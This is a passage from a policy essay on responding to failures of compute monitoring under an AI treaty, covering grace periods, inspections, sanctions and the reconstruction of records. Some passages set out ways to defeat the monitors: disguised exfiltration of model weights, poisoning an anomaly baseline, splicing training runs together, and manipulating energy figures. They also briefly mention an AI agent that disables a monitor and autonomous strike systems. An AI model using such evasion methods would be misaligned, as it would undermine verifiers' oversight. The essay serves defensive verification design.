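When monitoring stops, an agreement could first require a freeze on new training and let approved services continue, rather than stopping every chip. Under the regime that Barnett considers, existing models could serve customers even while governments restricted training, because those models are not catastrophically dangerous. A freeze during an outage would delay the operator's research without interrupting the services that hospitals and banks use.

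It is hard to check that the operator obeys the freeze. If sensors that can distinguish training from inference still work, the verifier can watch for forbidden training. If those sensors have failed, the verifier has only the operator's word and must assume that hidden training may be under way.

Continuing to serve customers is also risky if the tap on the outgoing connection has failed, because somebody could send out a model disguised as ordinary answers. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second at about four bytes per token, 100,000 chips send out 800 megabytes of text a second. A connection with that capacity could carry a one-terabyte model in about 21 minutes. If the operator kept only 1,000 chips online for essential services and inspectors limited the connection to match, the same transfer would take about 35 hours.

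If the verifier cannot confirm a freeze, the next step is to limit the links between servers. RAND's proposals include a "fixed set" mechanism that would restrict which other chips a chip can communicate with. Until such a mechanism exists, inspectors would have to switch off or unplug the network equipment that connects the servers.

If 100,000 chips were divided into isolated groups of 16, one group would need almost 20 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, even at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, the cautious speed for an H100. Many models would still fit on 16 chips, so much of the work for customers could continue. But the groups would need some connection to customers and storage, and an operator might use it to train one model slowly across many groups. Inspectors would have to keep that connection's bandwidth low and monitor it.

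Barnett calls powering the chips down "a last resort" for cases in which states do not trust the monitoring. Inspectors from rival states would confirm that the chips had no power or were physically disconnected. A shutdown is the easiest restriction to verify, but it ends all the economic benefits of running existing models, so governments may be slow to agree to it.

A small exemption could protect essential services at little risk. A thousand H100s running at the cautious speed would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so if that many stayed on for hospitals during a two-week repair, no one could use them to complete a prohibited training run from scratch. The parties would have to name these services and assign chips to them before any outage, because otherwise an operator could declare all its work essential when the monitors failed.

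### A grace period for 100,000 chips

The training limit determines the length of a grace period. Suppose an agreement prohibits training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and all monitoring of chip use fails at a site with 100,000 H100s. At the cautious speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the whole site, a training run would reach the limit in about 28 hours.

The verifier should first reduce the limit by any computing that it could not account for in earlier gaps. It also needs time to stop the chips and confirm that they have stopped. This gives

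grace period = (*Q* − *C*₀) / (*N* × *P* × *U*) − *R*

The fraction is the earlier formula for the time a site needs to reach the limit, with *C*₀ set to the unexplained computing from past gaps. *R* is the time needed to stop and check.

If earlier gaps could have hidden 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the remaining 8 × 10²⁴ would take about 22 hours. Suppose inspectors need 12 hours to reach the site and another two to supervise the shutdown. If they set out only when the grace period ends, *R* is 14 hours and the grace period is about 8 hours. If they leave as soon as the alarm sounds, they travel during the grace period, so *R* is only two hours and the grace period can be about 20 hours.

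Sending inspectors early therefore gives the operator 12 more hours to repair the fault, and may avoid a shutdown costing more than $1.6 million an hour. The savings would easily cover the cost of a wasted journey. The inspectors might also be able to install a spare monitor.

The grace period should shrink after each use, so that an operator could not gain 8 unmonitored hours every month by breaking its own monitors. If the monitors came back after 8 hours, the site could have performed another 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Unless other evidence accounted for that time, the next grace period would be about 13 minutes if inspectors waited for it to end before leaving, or 12 hours if they left immediately.

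By the same calculation, a grace period cannot work if the operator already has a permitted model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because further training could take it to the limit in less than three hours, long before any inspector arrived. A new model could also reach the draft treaty's lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. In either case, the site would need inspectors already there or an agreed way to separate the servers within the first hour or two.

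## What governments should do while they cannot see

A grace period gives engineers time to repair the monitors and governments time to decide what else to do. Governments will often have to decide before they know who caused the gap or whether the operator took advantage of it. Precautions, such as guarding the gates, can make sense even if the operator is innocent, and governments should choose them based on how much computing the gap could hide. Penalties, such as trade sanctions, should depend on evidence that somebody did something wrong.

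### The order of decisions

The table shows one workable order of decisions for a large site whose monitors have all failed. The mildest steps come first because they need little evidence and are easy to undo.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, within minutes | Operator and verifier, each separately | Several missed heartbeats | A notice that the monitor works again |
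| Protection of the site, within the hour | Host state, under a duty it accepted beforehand | The same | A count of the chips and a check of the seals |
| Joint inquiry into the cause, from the first day | A standing commission of both sides | Any gap without an obvious cause | Agreement on the cause |
| Urgent inspection, within a day | An automatic rule or the treaty's council | Enough possible hidden computing to matter | Independent records that account for the time |
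| Restrictions, when the grace period ends | The treaty's council, or a rule agreed beforehand | A gap that could hide a prohibited run | Working monitors, or inspectors on site |
| Sanctions, after days or weeks | Individual governments, on the council's advice | Proof of sabotage, or refusal of access without good reason | Access and repair |
| Force, as a last resort | In practice, individual governments | Strong evidence of grave and imminent danger, from a source other than the gap | Confirmation that the danger has passed |

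Protecting the site means keeping the chips, the storage drives and the broken monitor where they are. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar provision. Once its council calls for an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Until it does, other parties may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave it.

A search at the gate could stop a crew from driving away with servers, but it would not stop someone from sending a model over the network, so the host state should also limit the outgoing connection until a spare tap is running. The engineers who install the spare should seal the failed tap in a box instead of repairing it, because it may be the best evidence of what happened.

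### Who has to be told

American power companies already have to report when they can't monitor the grid, even if nothing else goes wrong. Under EOP-004, a North American Electric Reliability Corporation standard, a company must report if a staffed control center completely loses the ability to monitor or control the grid for 30 minutes.

Laws on AI are mostly triggered by harm. The table compares three of them with the grid standard and shows how much computation 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do before each deadline.

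| Rule | What has to be reported | Deadline | Possible computing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-004 | 30 minutes without monitoring or control of the grid | 24 hours, or the end of the next working day if later | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 15 days |
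| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 6.9 × 10²⁴ to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Losing sight of a training cluster, for example because a cable was cut, would not in itself trigger any of the three AI rules. California's list of incidents covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. An AI agent that disabled a monitor might fall into the last category, but only if it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

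The EU's definition of a serious incident requires consequences such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. Hacking a monitor might be part of such a breach. But the AI rules bind companies that develop models, not those that only own the building, and a building owner may be the first to notice that a network tap has stopped working.

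A notification duty for compute monitoring should make the loss of monitoring itself reportable, as the grid standard does. The grid's 30-minute threshold would be acceptable at a site with 100,000 H100s, which could perform about 7 × 10²² FLOP in that time, but it would be too long at Colossus 2, which could pass the draft treaty's limit for a new model in 28 minutes. The first notice would need to state only which instruments had stopped and when, and a later notice would give the cause.

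Even a brief outage notice reveals sensitive information. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a rival could learn from patterns of outages how reliable a country's computing base is. A public notice would also reveal to a covert adversary when it could act unseen. The operator should therefore notify the verifier confidentially, and the verifier should pass on only what other governments need in order to respond.

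### What governments may infer from a gap

Nuclear law offers a precedent for acting despite uncertainty. INFCIRC/153 is the model for safeguards agreements between the IAEA and countries without nuclear weapons. Under its paragraph 19, the agency's board can report a country to the United Nations Security Council if inspectors cannot confirm that its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators doubted inspectors would ever be able to prove that a country had diverted material, and wanted the board to be able to act without proof.

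However, paragraph 19 does not let the board treat every gap as proof of a violation. The board has to consider how much assurance the agency's other measures provide, and give the country "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. Paragraph 18 lets the board first demand any action that is essential and urgent for verification. Carlson argues that the board cannot conclude that material went into weapons merely because it is unaccounted for. The evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, which is the usual standard in international fact-finding.

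That standard seems to conflict with a power to report mere inability to verify. Carlson answers that refusing to cooperate is itself a serious breach, so the board can find a country in breach for making inspection impossible without deciding what it was hiding. But the board has sometimes been lenient even about serious failures. When South Korea and Egypt turned out not to have declared some nuclear material or activities, it expressed serious concern but did not find either country in non-compliance.

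Paragraph 76(d) of the model agreement also allows a country to limit access temporarily when unusual circumstances, such as a major safety problem, require it. The country and the agency must then promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. Nobody had used the provision by 2022, but Carlson infers from it that a country is refusing to cooperate if it makes no good-faith effort to find an alternative. The owner of a burning data center can reasonably keep inspectors out of the building, but it can still let them read the meter at the substation and talk to the night-shift staff.

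An AI agreement could adopt both rules. Governments could then report "we cannot verify this site" without accusing anyone of a secret training run, and the operator would know how to clear itself. But if the report automatically led to severe penalties, an attacker could get an innocent country punished by breaking its monitors.

### Causing a gap and suffering one

How much a verifier can learn from a gap in monitoring depends on who caused it. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that a site is hiding a prohibited run. In any month, an honest site has a 2% chance of an unexplained outage, and a cheating site has a 20% chance because its operator may cause one. An outage then raises the probability of cheating to about 9%. Suppose also that cheating operators turn inspectors away 60% of the time and honest operators 5% of the time. If the operator does so after the outage, the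 probability rises to about 55%, making cheating slightly more likely than not.

Now suppose a foreign missile caused the outage. Unless the attacker chose the site because of evidence that the verifier lacks, the missile was as likely to hit an honest site as a cheating one, so the probability of cheating stays at 1%. Even an honest government under attack has reason to keep foreigners away from its damaged buildings. If 50% of honest governments and 90% of cheating ones would refuse access, a refusal raises the probability only to about 2%.

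These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on the exact values. The presumption of guilt that Baker and colleagues describe for uncooperative provers is fairly sound in peacetime but poor after an air strike. A party may also suffer a gap in monitoring and then prolong it, as Iran did when it kept inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. In such a case, the presumption should start when the party rejects a safe alternative.

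A site's chips could have done the same computing during a monitoring gap whether its own technician or a foreign air force cut the cable. Both cases therefore call for the same inspection and the same limits on computing, but only a party that caused or prolonged the gap should face sanctions. The agreement could also compensate an innocent operator for a shutdown, to give it less reason to resist.

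### Clarification and inspection

Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly intrusive responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It can then investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more records or interviewing more staff. This burdens both sides, which also gives the prover a reason to keep its monitors working well.

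If doubts remain, the two sides can let the compliance tests reveal more than usual, or let people as well as software read the prover's declarations. The prover's own employees would read them first. In the most extreme case, the verifier would inspect the code itself, which would then no longer be confidential. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover shut down some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

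Baker and colleagues reason that a focused investigation resolves at least some of the ambiguity, because it either finds clearer evidence of a violation or fails to find any. This is less true when there are no records at all for a period. Interviewing twice as many employees may help, but re-running twice as many recorded jobs won't show what happened during the unrecorded hours.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for clarification. When one country notifies another of a concern, the second must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The model for this rule, the Chemical Weapons Convention, allows ten days. Scher and colleagues shortened the period because AI develops quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

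The draft treaty's diplomatic deadlines are too long for a large site. In five days, 100,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seventeen times the draft's limit for a new model. If a country waited the full five days before the council called an inspection, and the host then used its full 24 hours, the total would reach 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft does allow parties to request an inspection without waiting, and it gives inspectors continuing access to monitored sites. But once that access breaks down, a large site could exceed the limit long before the deadlines pass.

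The draft treaty's bigger weakness is that a challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft treaty also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the council changes the number. That seems enough to investigate suspected secret sites, but not to check routine faults at thousands of monitors.

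An automatic trigger would avoid the need for consensus. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They argue that countries tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They therefore propose a global monitoring network in which unusual compute data would trigger an inspection even if no government had made an accusation.

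The idea came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026. Whether it works will depend on how the triggers are calibrated, which its designers leave for later. If 2,000 monitors together had two faults a day and every alert led to an inspection, there would be about 730 inspections a year, nearly all because of ordinary faults. But a trigger based only on strange readings would miss a site that had stopped sending any.

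A better trigger for inspections would be the amount of computing that a gap could hide. Inspectors could set out once this reached 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the draft treaty's limit for a new model, unless records from another instrument accounted for the time. They would leave for a site with 100,000 H100s after 42 minutes and for one with 1,000 after about three days, so short faults at small sites would not trigger inspections.

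An attacker could still abuse this trigger by jamming the monitors at a rival's data center to get foreign inspectors inside. But a visit harms the rival much less than a shutdown would. Using inspectors both sides have approved, as the draft treaty requires, would also reduce the risk of spying.

Someone then has to decide whether the inspectors have learned enough. Daley compares this decision to the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not results from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections.

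The same argument could follow any gap in monitoring. Opponents of an agreement could cite anything the other side might have done in the missing hours as proof that the agreement had failed, and demand access that the other side would regard as spying. Daley recommends testing instruments jointly before governments harden their positions, and agreeing beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Governments would then have less to decide during a crisis.

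### Restrictions and sanctions

If neither the instruments nor the inspectors can account for the gap, the next step is to restrict computing. The decision should follow a rule or come from a council that both sides accepted in advance, and the restrictions should end when monitoring resumes. If they lasted until the operator proved its innocence, they might never end, because an honest operator often has no record of the hours when every instrument was down.

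Sanctions need more evidence because they are meant to harm the country they target. Under the draft treaty, if the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require a country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Daley suggests enhanced inspections or suspending reciprocal market access. A country would qualify for sanctions if it deliberately broke a monitor, regardless of what it did during the outage, or if it kept inspectors out without offering an alternative.

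The hardest case is a prover with a long series of gaps, each with a plausible excuse. Baker and colleagues propose imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. If each unexplained gap drew a tenth of the penalty for a proven violation, a prover that used ten gaps to train a model would receive the full penalty. But honest provers have unexplained gaps too, so the partial penalty should apply only to gaps beyond the number of faults that the two sides agreed to expect.

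Governments should also promise to lift sanctions once inspectors return and the monitors work again, so that the sanctioned country gains something by restoring access. They should not require it to first confess to a violation that nobody can establish, because it would then have little reason to cooperate, particularly if it is innocent.

### Force and the mistaken strike

Article XII of the draft treaty permits Protective Actions, which can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. These actions require credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. (Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at all cognitive tasks.) Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

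A country can decide on such an action alone. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it may delay publication for security reasons. The other parties agree not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that the consultation deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

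A monitoring gap should not count as credible evidence under this article, because it shows only that something could have happened. But the draft does not define "credible", so this is open to dispute. The draft should state that an outage or a refusal of access can justify an inspection or restrictions, but that using force requires separate evidence of dangerous work.

An attack can also destroy the monitoring needed to end the dispute. Under the draft, an attack has to stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone. But bombs that hit a data center will probably also hit its taps and sensors, and may drive out the inspectors. The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium this way.

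Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage without waiting for a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 strategy, countries would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The methods range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack first because the other could still retaliate.

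There is a serious case for deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their data centers. Data centers are relatively easy to sabotage because they are large, fixed and dependent on outside electricity. A country that expected to lose its project to sabotage would have less reason to race. The threat also requires no inspectors or trust, and it remains when a network tap fails. An operator would be reckless to cause a monitoring gap if a rival might attack during it.

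The weakness lies in deciding when to attack. Let *p* be the probability that a project is dangerous, *M* the harm from attacking an innocent one, and *B* the harm from failing to attack a dangerous one. Attacking does less harm on average if

*p* > *M* / (*M* + *B*)

If leaders think missing a dangerous project would be nine times as bad as a mistaken attack, they will attack once *p* exceeds 10%. In the earlier example, an unexplained outage raised *p* from 1% to 9%, so one more suspicious report would be enough to start an attack, even though the site would still be innocent in almost nine cases out of ten. If they think missing a project would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and they were on the verge of attacking before the monitor failed.

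So deterrence by sabotage needs good monitoring at least as much as a treaty does. Working monitors let an innocent country keep its rival's estimate of *p* low. If they fail, the estimate rises even though the country has done nothing new, and the rival may strike by mistake. Covert sabotage adds to the problem because a cyberattack on a data center may disable its monitors as well as its chips, leaving the attacker unsure whether it succeeded and the victim unsure whether worse is coming.

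The formula leaves out the option of waiting. A government that expects inspectors within a day should attack now only if the danger would become unstoppable before they arrive. A site with 1,000 H100s poses no such danger, since it needs 29 days to reach even the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Colossus 2 could pass that limit before inspectors set out, but exceeding a cautious legal limit would not in itself mean gaining an unbeatable weapon. Governments would face real pressure to strike at once only if they had reason to believe that a site was close to a decisive breakthrough.

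### Plan A and the danger of a late breakdown

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published *AI 2040 Plan A*, a plan for slowing AI down that it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country declares its computing to the other, and companies publish what happens in their research data centers while keeping customers' use private.

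Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if inspectors came only once a month, a company could do what it liked between visits. Logs that update publicly in real time would let rival companies and governments notice a dangerous project almost at once. But an observer who relies on live logs loses track of the site as soon as the logs stop, and Kokotajlo names a loss of transparency as one way the deal could break down.

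For such a breakdown, the plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips in each country's new data centers would need regular codes from the other country to keep working. Each country would also build these data centers abroad, within its rival's reach, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's reasoning that if the deal dissolved, the United States and Canada would move to take over the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep the Americans from getting them. Kokotajlo hopes that destroying compute this way would do great economic damage but cause little bloodshed, making it less likely to lead to a world war than missile strikes on an enemy's home territory. He wants countries to use it only as a last resort.

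Plan A includes few of the steps that should come before that. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes how each country could destroy the other's computing but gives no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, when the two governments disagree over a risky line of Chinese research, their presidents "bargain and threaten" until they reach a deal. The essay argues that neither country would put much of its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing what would happen before the rival used that power.

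A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and thought it had struck the right balance. He or she added that transparency and mutual destruction would improve on the present even if countries had to handle disputes case by case, and that the group would welcome a better procedure. That may be a reasonable answer for a research dispute that can run for months, but it is a poor one for a monitoring gap. If a site in Mongolia stopped publishing its logs at midnight, Beijing would need to know that night whether to telephone, send inspectors or stop sending codes. The draft treaty would provide part of the missing procedure if its deadlines were shorter and its inspections faster.

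The same essay points to a difference from nuclear deterrence. Both sides know that radar stations can detect missiles and bombers, so each has a fairly clear signal that an attack has begun. Governments would have no comparable signal that a rival had begun a dangerous AI project. They would depend on experts who often disagree, and a gap in the logs would leave those experts with even less evidence.

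The risk grows with time. Plan A pauses progress in AI software around 2030 but lets the world keep building data centers. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing would make an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems do AI research and improve one another very rapidly) about five times faster. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than before the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040.

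An explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. The draft treaty allows five days for clarification, which is about 1% of a year, a third of two weeks, and longer than a day. These estimates are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, a procedure that worked when the deal began could be useless within a few years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, another co-author of the plan, accepts that building more data centers makes sense only if verification and the destruction mechanism are both reliable.

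Forethought also doubts that a country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each country fears retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centers after an American violation, since China would lose its own in return. The country that cheated might also have copied its models elsewhere before it lost the chips. A president who hesitated for a few days might act too late.

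Forethought raises the possibility of using highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat of bombing more believable, but a monitoring error could then start a war. If such a system watched 1,000 sites and wrongly identified a violation at each of them once in 10,000 days, it would bomb an innocent site every ten days on average. If it treated missing data as a violation, anyone who could jam a monitor could trigger an air strike.

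A safer alternative, which Forethought leans towards, is to stop the growth in computing first and let software improve slowly. A gap in monitoring would then stay roughly as dangerous as it was at the start, instead of becoming more dangerous every year. However, software improvements leak more easily to secret projects and may produce AI systems whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. The slower growth in what a gap could hide is a strong argument for this approach if a government is unsure whether its monitors will keep working.

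### Hotlines and promises not to interfere

A government that can no longer monitor a rival's data center can at least ask what happened. Scher and colleagues recommend AI hotlines between key US and Chinese officials, which they say governments could set up now. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 might serve this purpose. It would need staff on duty at all hours who understood the monitors, and a connection that didn't pass through the data center or its usual network.

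A useful first message would state when each instrument stopped, what the operator thinks happened, whether the chips are still running, and when inspectors can come. Without such a message, the rival is left to imagine the worst. The rival cannot take the message on trust, but inspectors can check specific claims later, and the electricity company's records could contradict a government that lies about a power cut.

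A hotline is most useful when a third party caused the gap to set two countries against each other. If the United States and China both report that they lost the same signal at the same second, neither has to assume that the other cut it. The draft treaty would make such comparisons easier, because its technical body must pass everything it receives to both countries unfiltered. A hotline is much less useful when one of the governments is using the gap to cheat, because that government will use the hotline to stall.

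Governments can also promise not to disrupt one another's monitoring. The draft treaty forbids countries from interfering with "national technical means", a country's own tools for watching others, such as satellites and signals intelligence. It also forbids deliberate concealment that obstructs this monitoring. Scher and colleagues borrowed the wording from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

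A ban on interfering with monitoring makes a gap in coverage much easier to interpret. If a country jams a satellite, it has broken the agreement, and nobody has to establish what it was hiding. Its rivals can demand that it stop, and they can impose sanctions for the jamming alone. Investigators still have to find out who was responsible.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment in their database, all in bilateral treaties. They think a non-interference clause would help a multilateral AI agreement, but it would be new and would have to cover more than the older clauses did. A network tap in a data center is equipment that both sides agreed to install, not a national tool, so the agreement needs a separate ban on disabling it. The clause should also protect the tap's power supply and communications link. Otherwise, a country could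 cut the cable outside without breaking the rule.

A ban on interfering with satellites would also fail to protect access to commercial images. Planet Labs withheld images of the Middle East, and the American government asked suppliers to do so, without interfering with anyone's satellites. An agreement that relied on such images would need its members to promise not to restrict sales to the verifier, or to supply the images themselves if they did.

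These promises would bind only the countries in the agreement. A treaty between the United States and China could forbid both countries from attacking monitored data centers in the Gulf, but it would not apply to Iran.

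## Re-establishing what happened after a gap

Once inspectors are back inside a data center, the verifier has to restore monitoring and find out what it can about the hours it missed. Restoring monitoring is more urgent, because the gap keeps growing until the instruments work. A sensible order is to secure the site, count the chips, replace the monitors, collect the stored records, re-run a sample of the recorded work, compare the totals and interview the staff, so that the verifier deals first with whatever somebody could still remove or alter.

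### Chips, monitors and a new baseline

The host state should have kept the chips, drives and broken monitors in place since the first hour of the gap, so inspectors can start by counting the chips. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. If a team needed two minutes per server, four teams would finish in about ten and a half hours. At larger sites, inspectors can check a random sample first, which can quickly reveal a large theft, and then do the full count.

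Inspectors compare serial numbers with the register from before the gap. A serial number on a metal cover is weak evidence of which chip is underneath, so each chip should also provide an attestation. If the register is in doubt, purchase and inventory records can help. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

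A new monitor may need to learn what normal work looks like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the verifier records the current a chip draws while it serves customers and while it idles. Software then flags later readings that differ from this baseline. On one H200, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer work, typically three seconds after each began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

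If the hardware or software changed during the gap, the old baseline may no longer fit, and an operator could corrupt the new one. When a baseline recording left out idle periods, the mistake was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. A little secret training during the recording is much harder to notice. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training and caused no extra alarms. Testing the monitor with a known training job did not expose the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

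The verifier should therefore choose and supervise the chips' work while recording a new baseline. It should also keep the old baseline, because an unexplained difference between the two is worth investigating.

### Sampling the records that survive

The verifier next collects the hashes that a cut-off tap stored and the operator's matching data, along with job logs and electricity readings. Billing records can show which customer used the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing such records to check how much compute restricted customers get from cloud companies. It notes that a customer could divide its work among several companies, which would have to share information to detect this.

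Routine deletion can erase records. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might keep sensitive customer data for only a few days, especially if nothing looks wrong. Deletion should be suspended automatically when a gap occurs.

As in routine inspections, the verifier checks a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, and a check always exposes a false one, *n* checks catch at least one with probability

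1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of records that is false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The formula does not include the total number of records. If 3,000 checks find no false records, then with 95% confidence no more than 0.1% of the records are false, whether there are a million or a billion.

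The verifier should sample the gap separately, though, because a hidden run is much easier to find among the gap's records than among a whole year's. Suppose the tap at the site with 10,000 H100s lost only its link for ten hours and kept recording, and that each record covers the same amount of computing. The site could perform 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, so a hidden run of 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for older models, would account for about 69% of the records. Three checks would have a 97% chance of exposing it. Over a whole year, the same run would account for only 0.08% of the site's computing, and a similar chance of exposing it would take about 3,800 checks or more.

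None of this works if the records are missing. When a tap has stopped recording, the operator can offer whatever records it likes for those hours, and the verifier can't detect unrecorded work by checking them, however many it checks. Even if only some records are missing, the verifier can't just draw another whenever the operator fails to produce one. A cheating operator will discard the false records and say they were lost, so the sample will look clean however large it is.

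Cankaya's rule that a missing record counts as a failed check prevents this, but an honest operator that had lost 1% of its data to faulty disks would then fail 95% of audits of 300 checks each. If the operator kept a second copy on separate disks and the losses were independent, only one record in 10,000 would be missing from both, and the operator would fail 3% of audits.

### Running recorded work again

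A record can match its hash and still describe work that never took place, so the verifier repeats some of the computation on machines it trusts. For a model that serves customers, it re-runs a sample of requests. For training, it starts from a snapshot that the developer saved during the run, repeats the training up to the next snapshot, and compares its result with that snapshot.

Cankaya proposes at least three separate groups of machines inside the prover's building, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Fast AI chips may be too complex for anyone to vouch for, so a simpler trusted device would give them the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed answer. A compromised chip then could not pass the test by copying that answer.

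Small rounding differences between chips can make an honest computation look false. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced the output of language models exactly, without identical hardware, by imitating several types of Nvidia chip in software. This works only if the operator has recorded details such as the chip type and software versions. Rounding errors are then useful evidence of which hardware and software did the work.

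Training is harder to check. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing" attacks, in which an operator joins genuine pieces of different training runs and presents them as one run. If a record of 1,000 stretches contained two of these false joins, re-running 50 stretches at random would find one only about 10% of the time. It is better to check every stretch with a test that needs little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. Operators could also write code that merely loads precomputed results, and Baker and colleagues concede that people may invent new attacks.

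### What energy use can show

If no record of the work survives, the electricity meter may be the best remaining evidence. Every operation uses energy, so the total limits how much computing took place. The energy left for hidden work is whatever remains after subtracting what the site would use with its chips idle and what the declared work needed:

*C* = (*E* − *E*₀ − *D*) / *r*

*C* is the number of hidden operations, *E* the metered energy, *E*₀ the idle energy, *D* the energy for declared work, and *r* the energy per hidden operation. The verifier can read *E* from its own meter but has to estimate *E*₀, *D* and *r*.

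The energy per operation varies a lot. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that the power an Nvidia A100 drew for the same calculation varied by up to 67% depending on the numbers used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation on an A100. An operator could run its declared work with numbers that take less energy to process, claim that it used numbers that take more, and use the energy saved for other work.

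The operator's efficiency is another source of error. Hardware utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches, counting every operation. Model utilisation counts only the operations that the model needs. It is lower during training because chips often repeat a calculation when that is quicker than fetching the stored result. If hardware utilisation is 50% and a fifth of the operations are repeats, model utilisation is 40%. An operator that claims to perform those repeats but doesn't can use that fifth of its operations for hidden work.

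Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume efficient operation, so that an operator cannot hide computing by pretending to be inefficient. But an honest operator may be inefficient. If the verifier assumes 50% model utilisation and the operator achieved only 30%, its declared work will explain just 60% of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues would let the verifier offer technical help to operators that fall short, or cap how much repetition it accepts.

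### An unexplained 15 megawatt-hours

Suppose a sealed meter at the site with 10,000 H100s recorded 90 megawatt-hours (MWh) over ten hours in which all the other instruments failed. The site would have used 30 MWh with its chips idle. The operator declares 9.3 × 10²² FLOP of work, which the verifier accepts as genuine. The verifier expects that work to have used another 45 MWh, which leaves 15 MWh unexplained.

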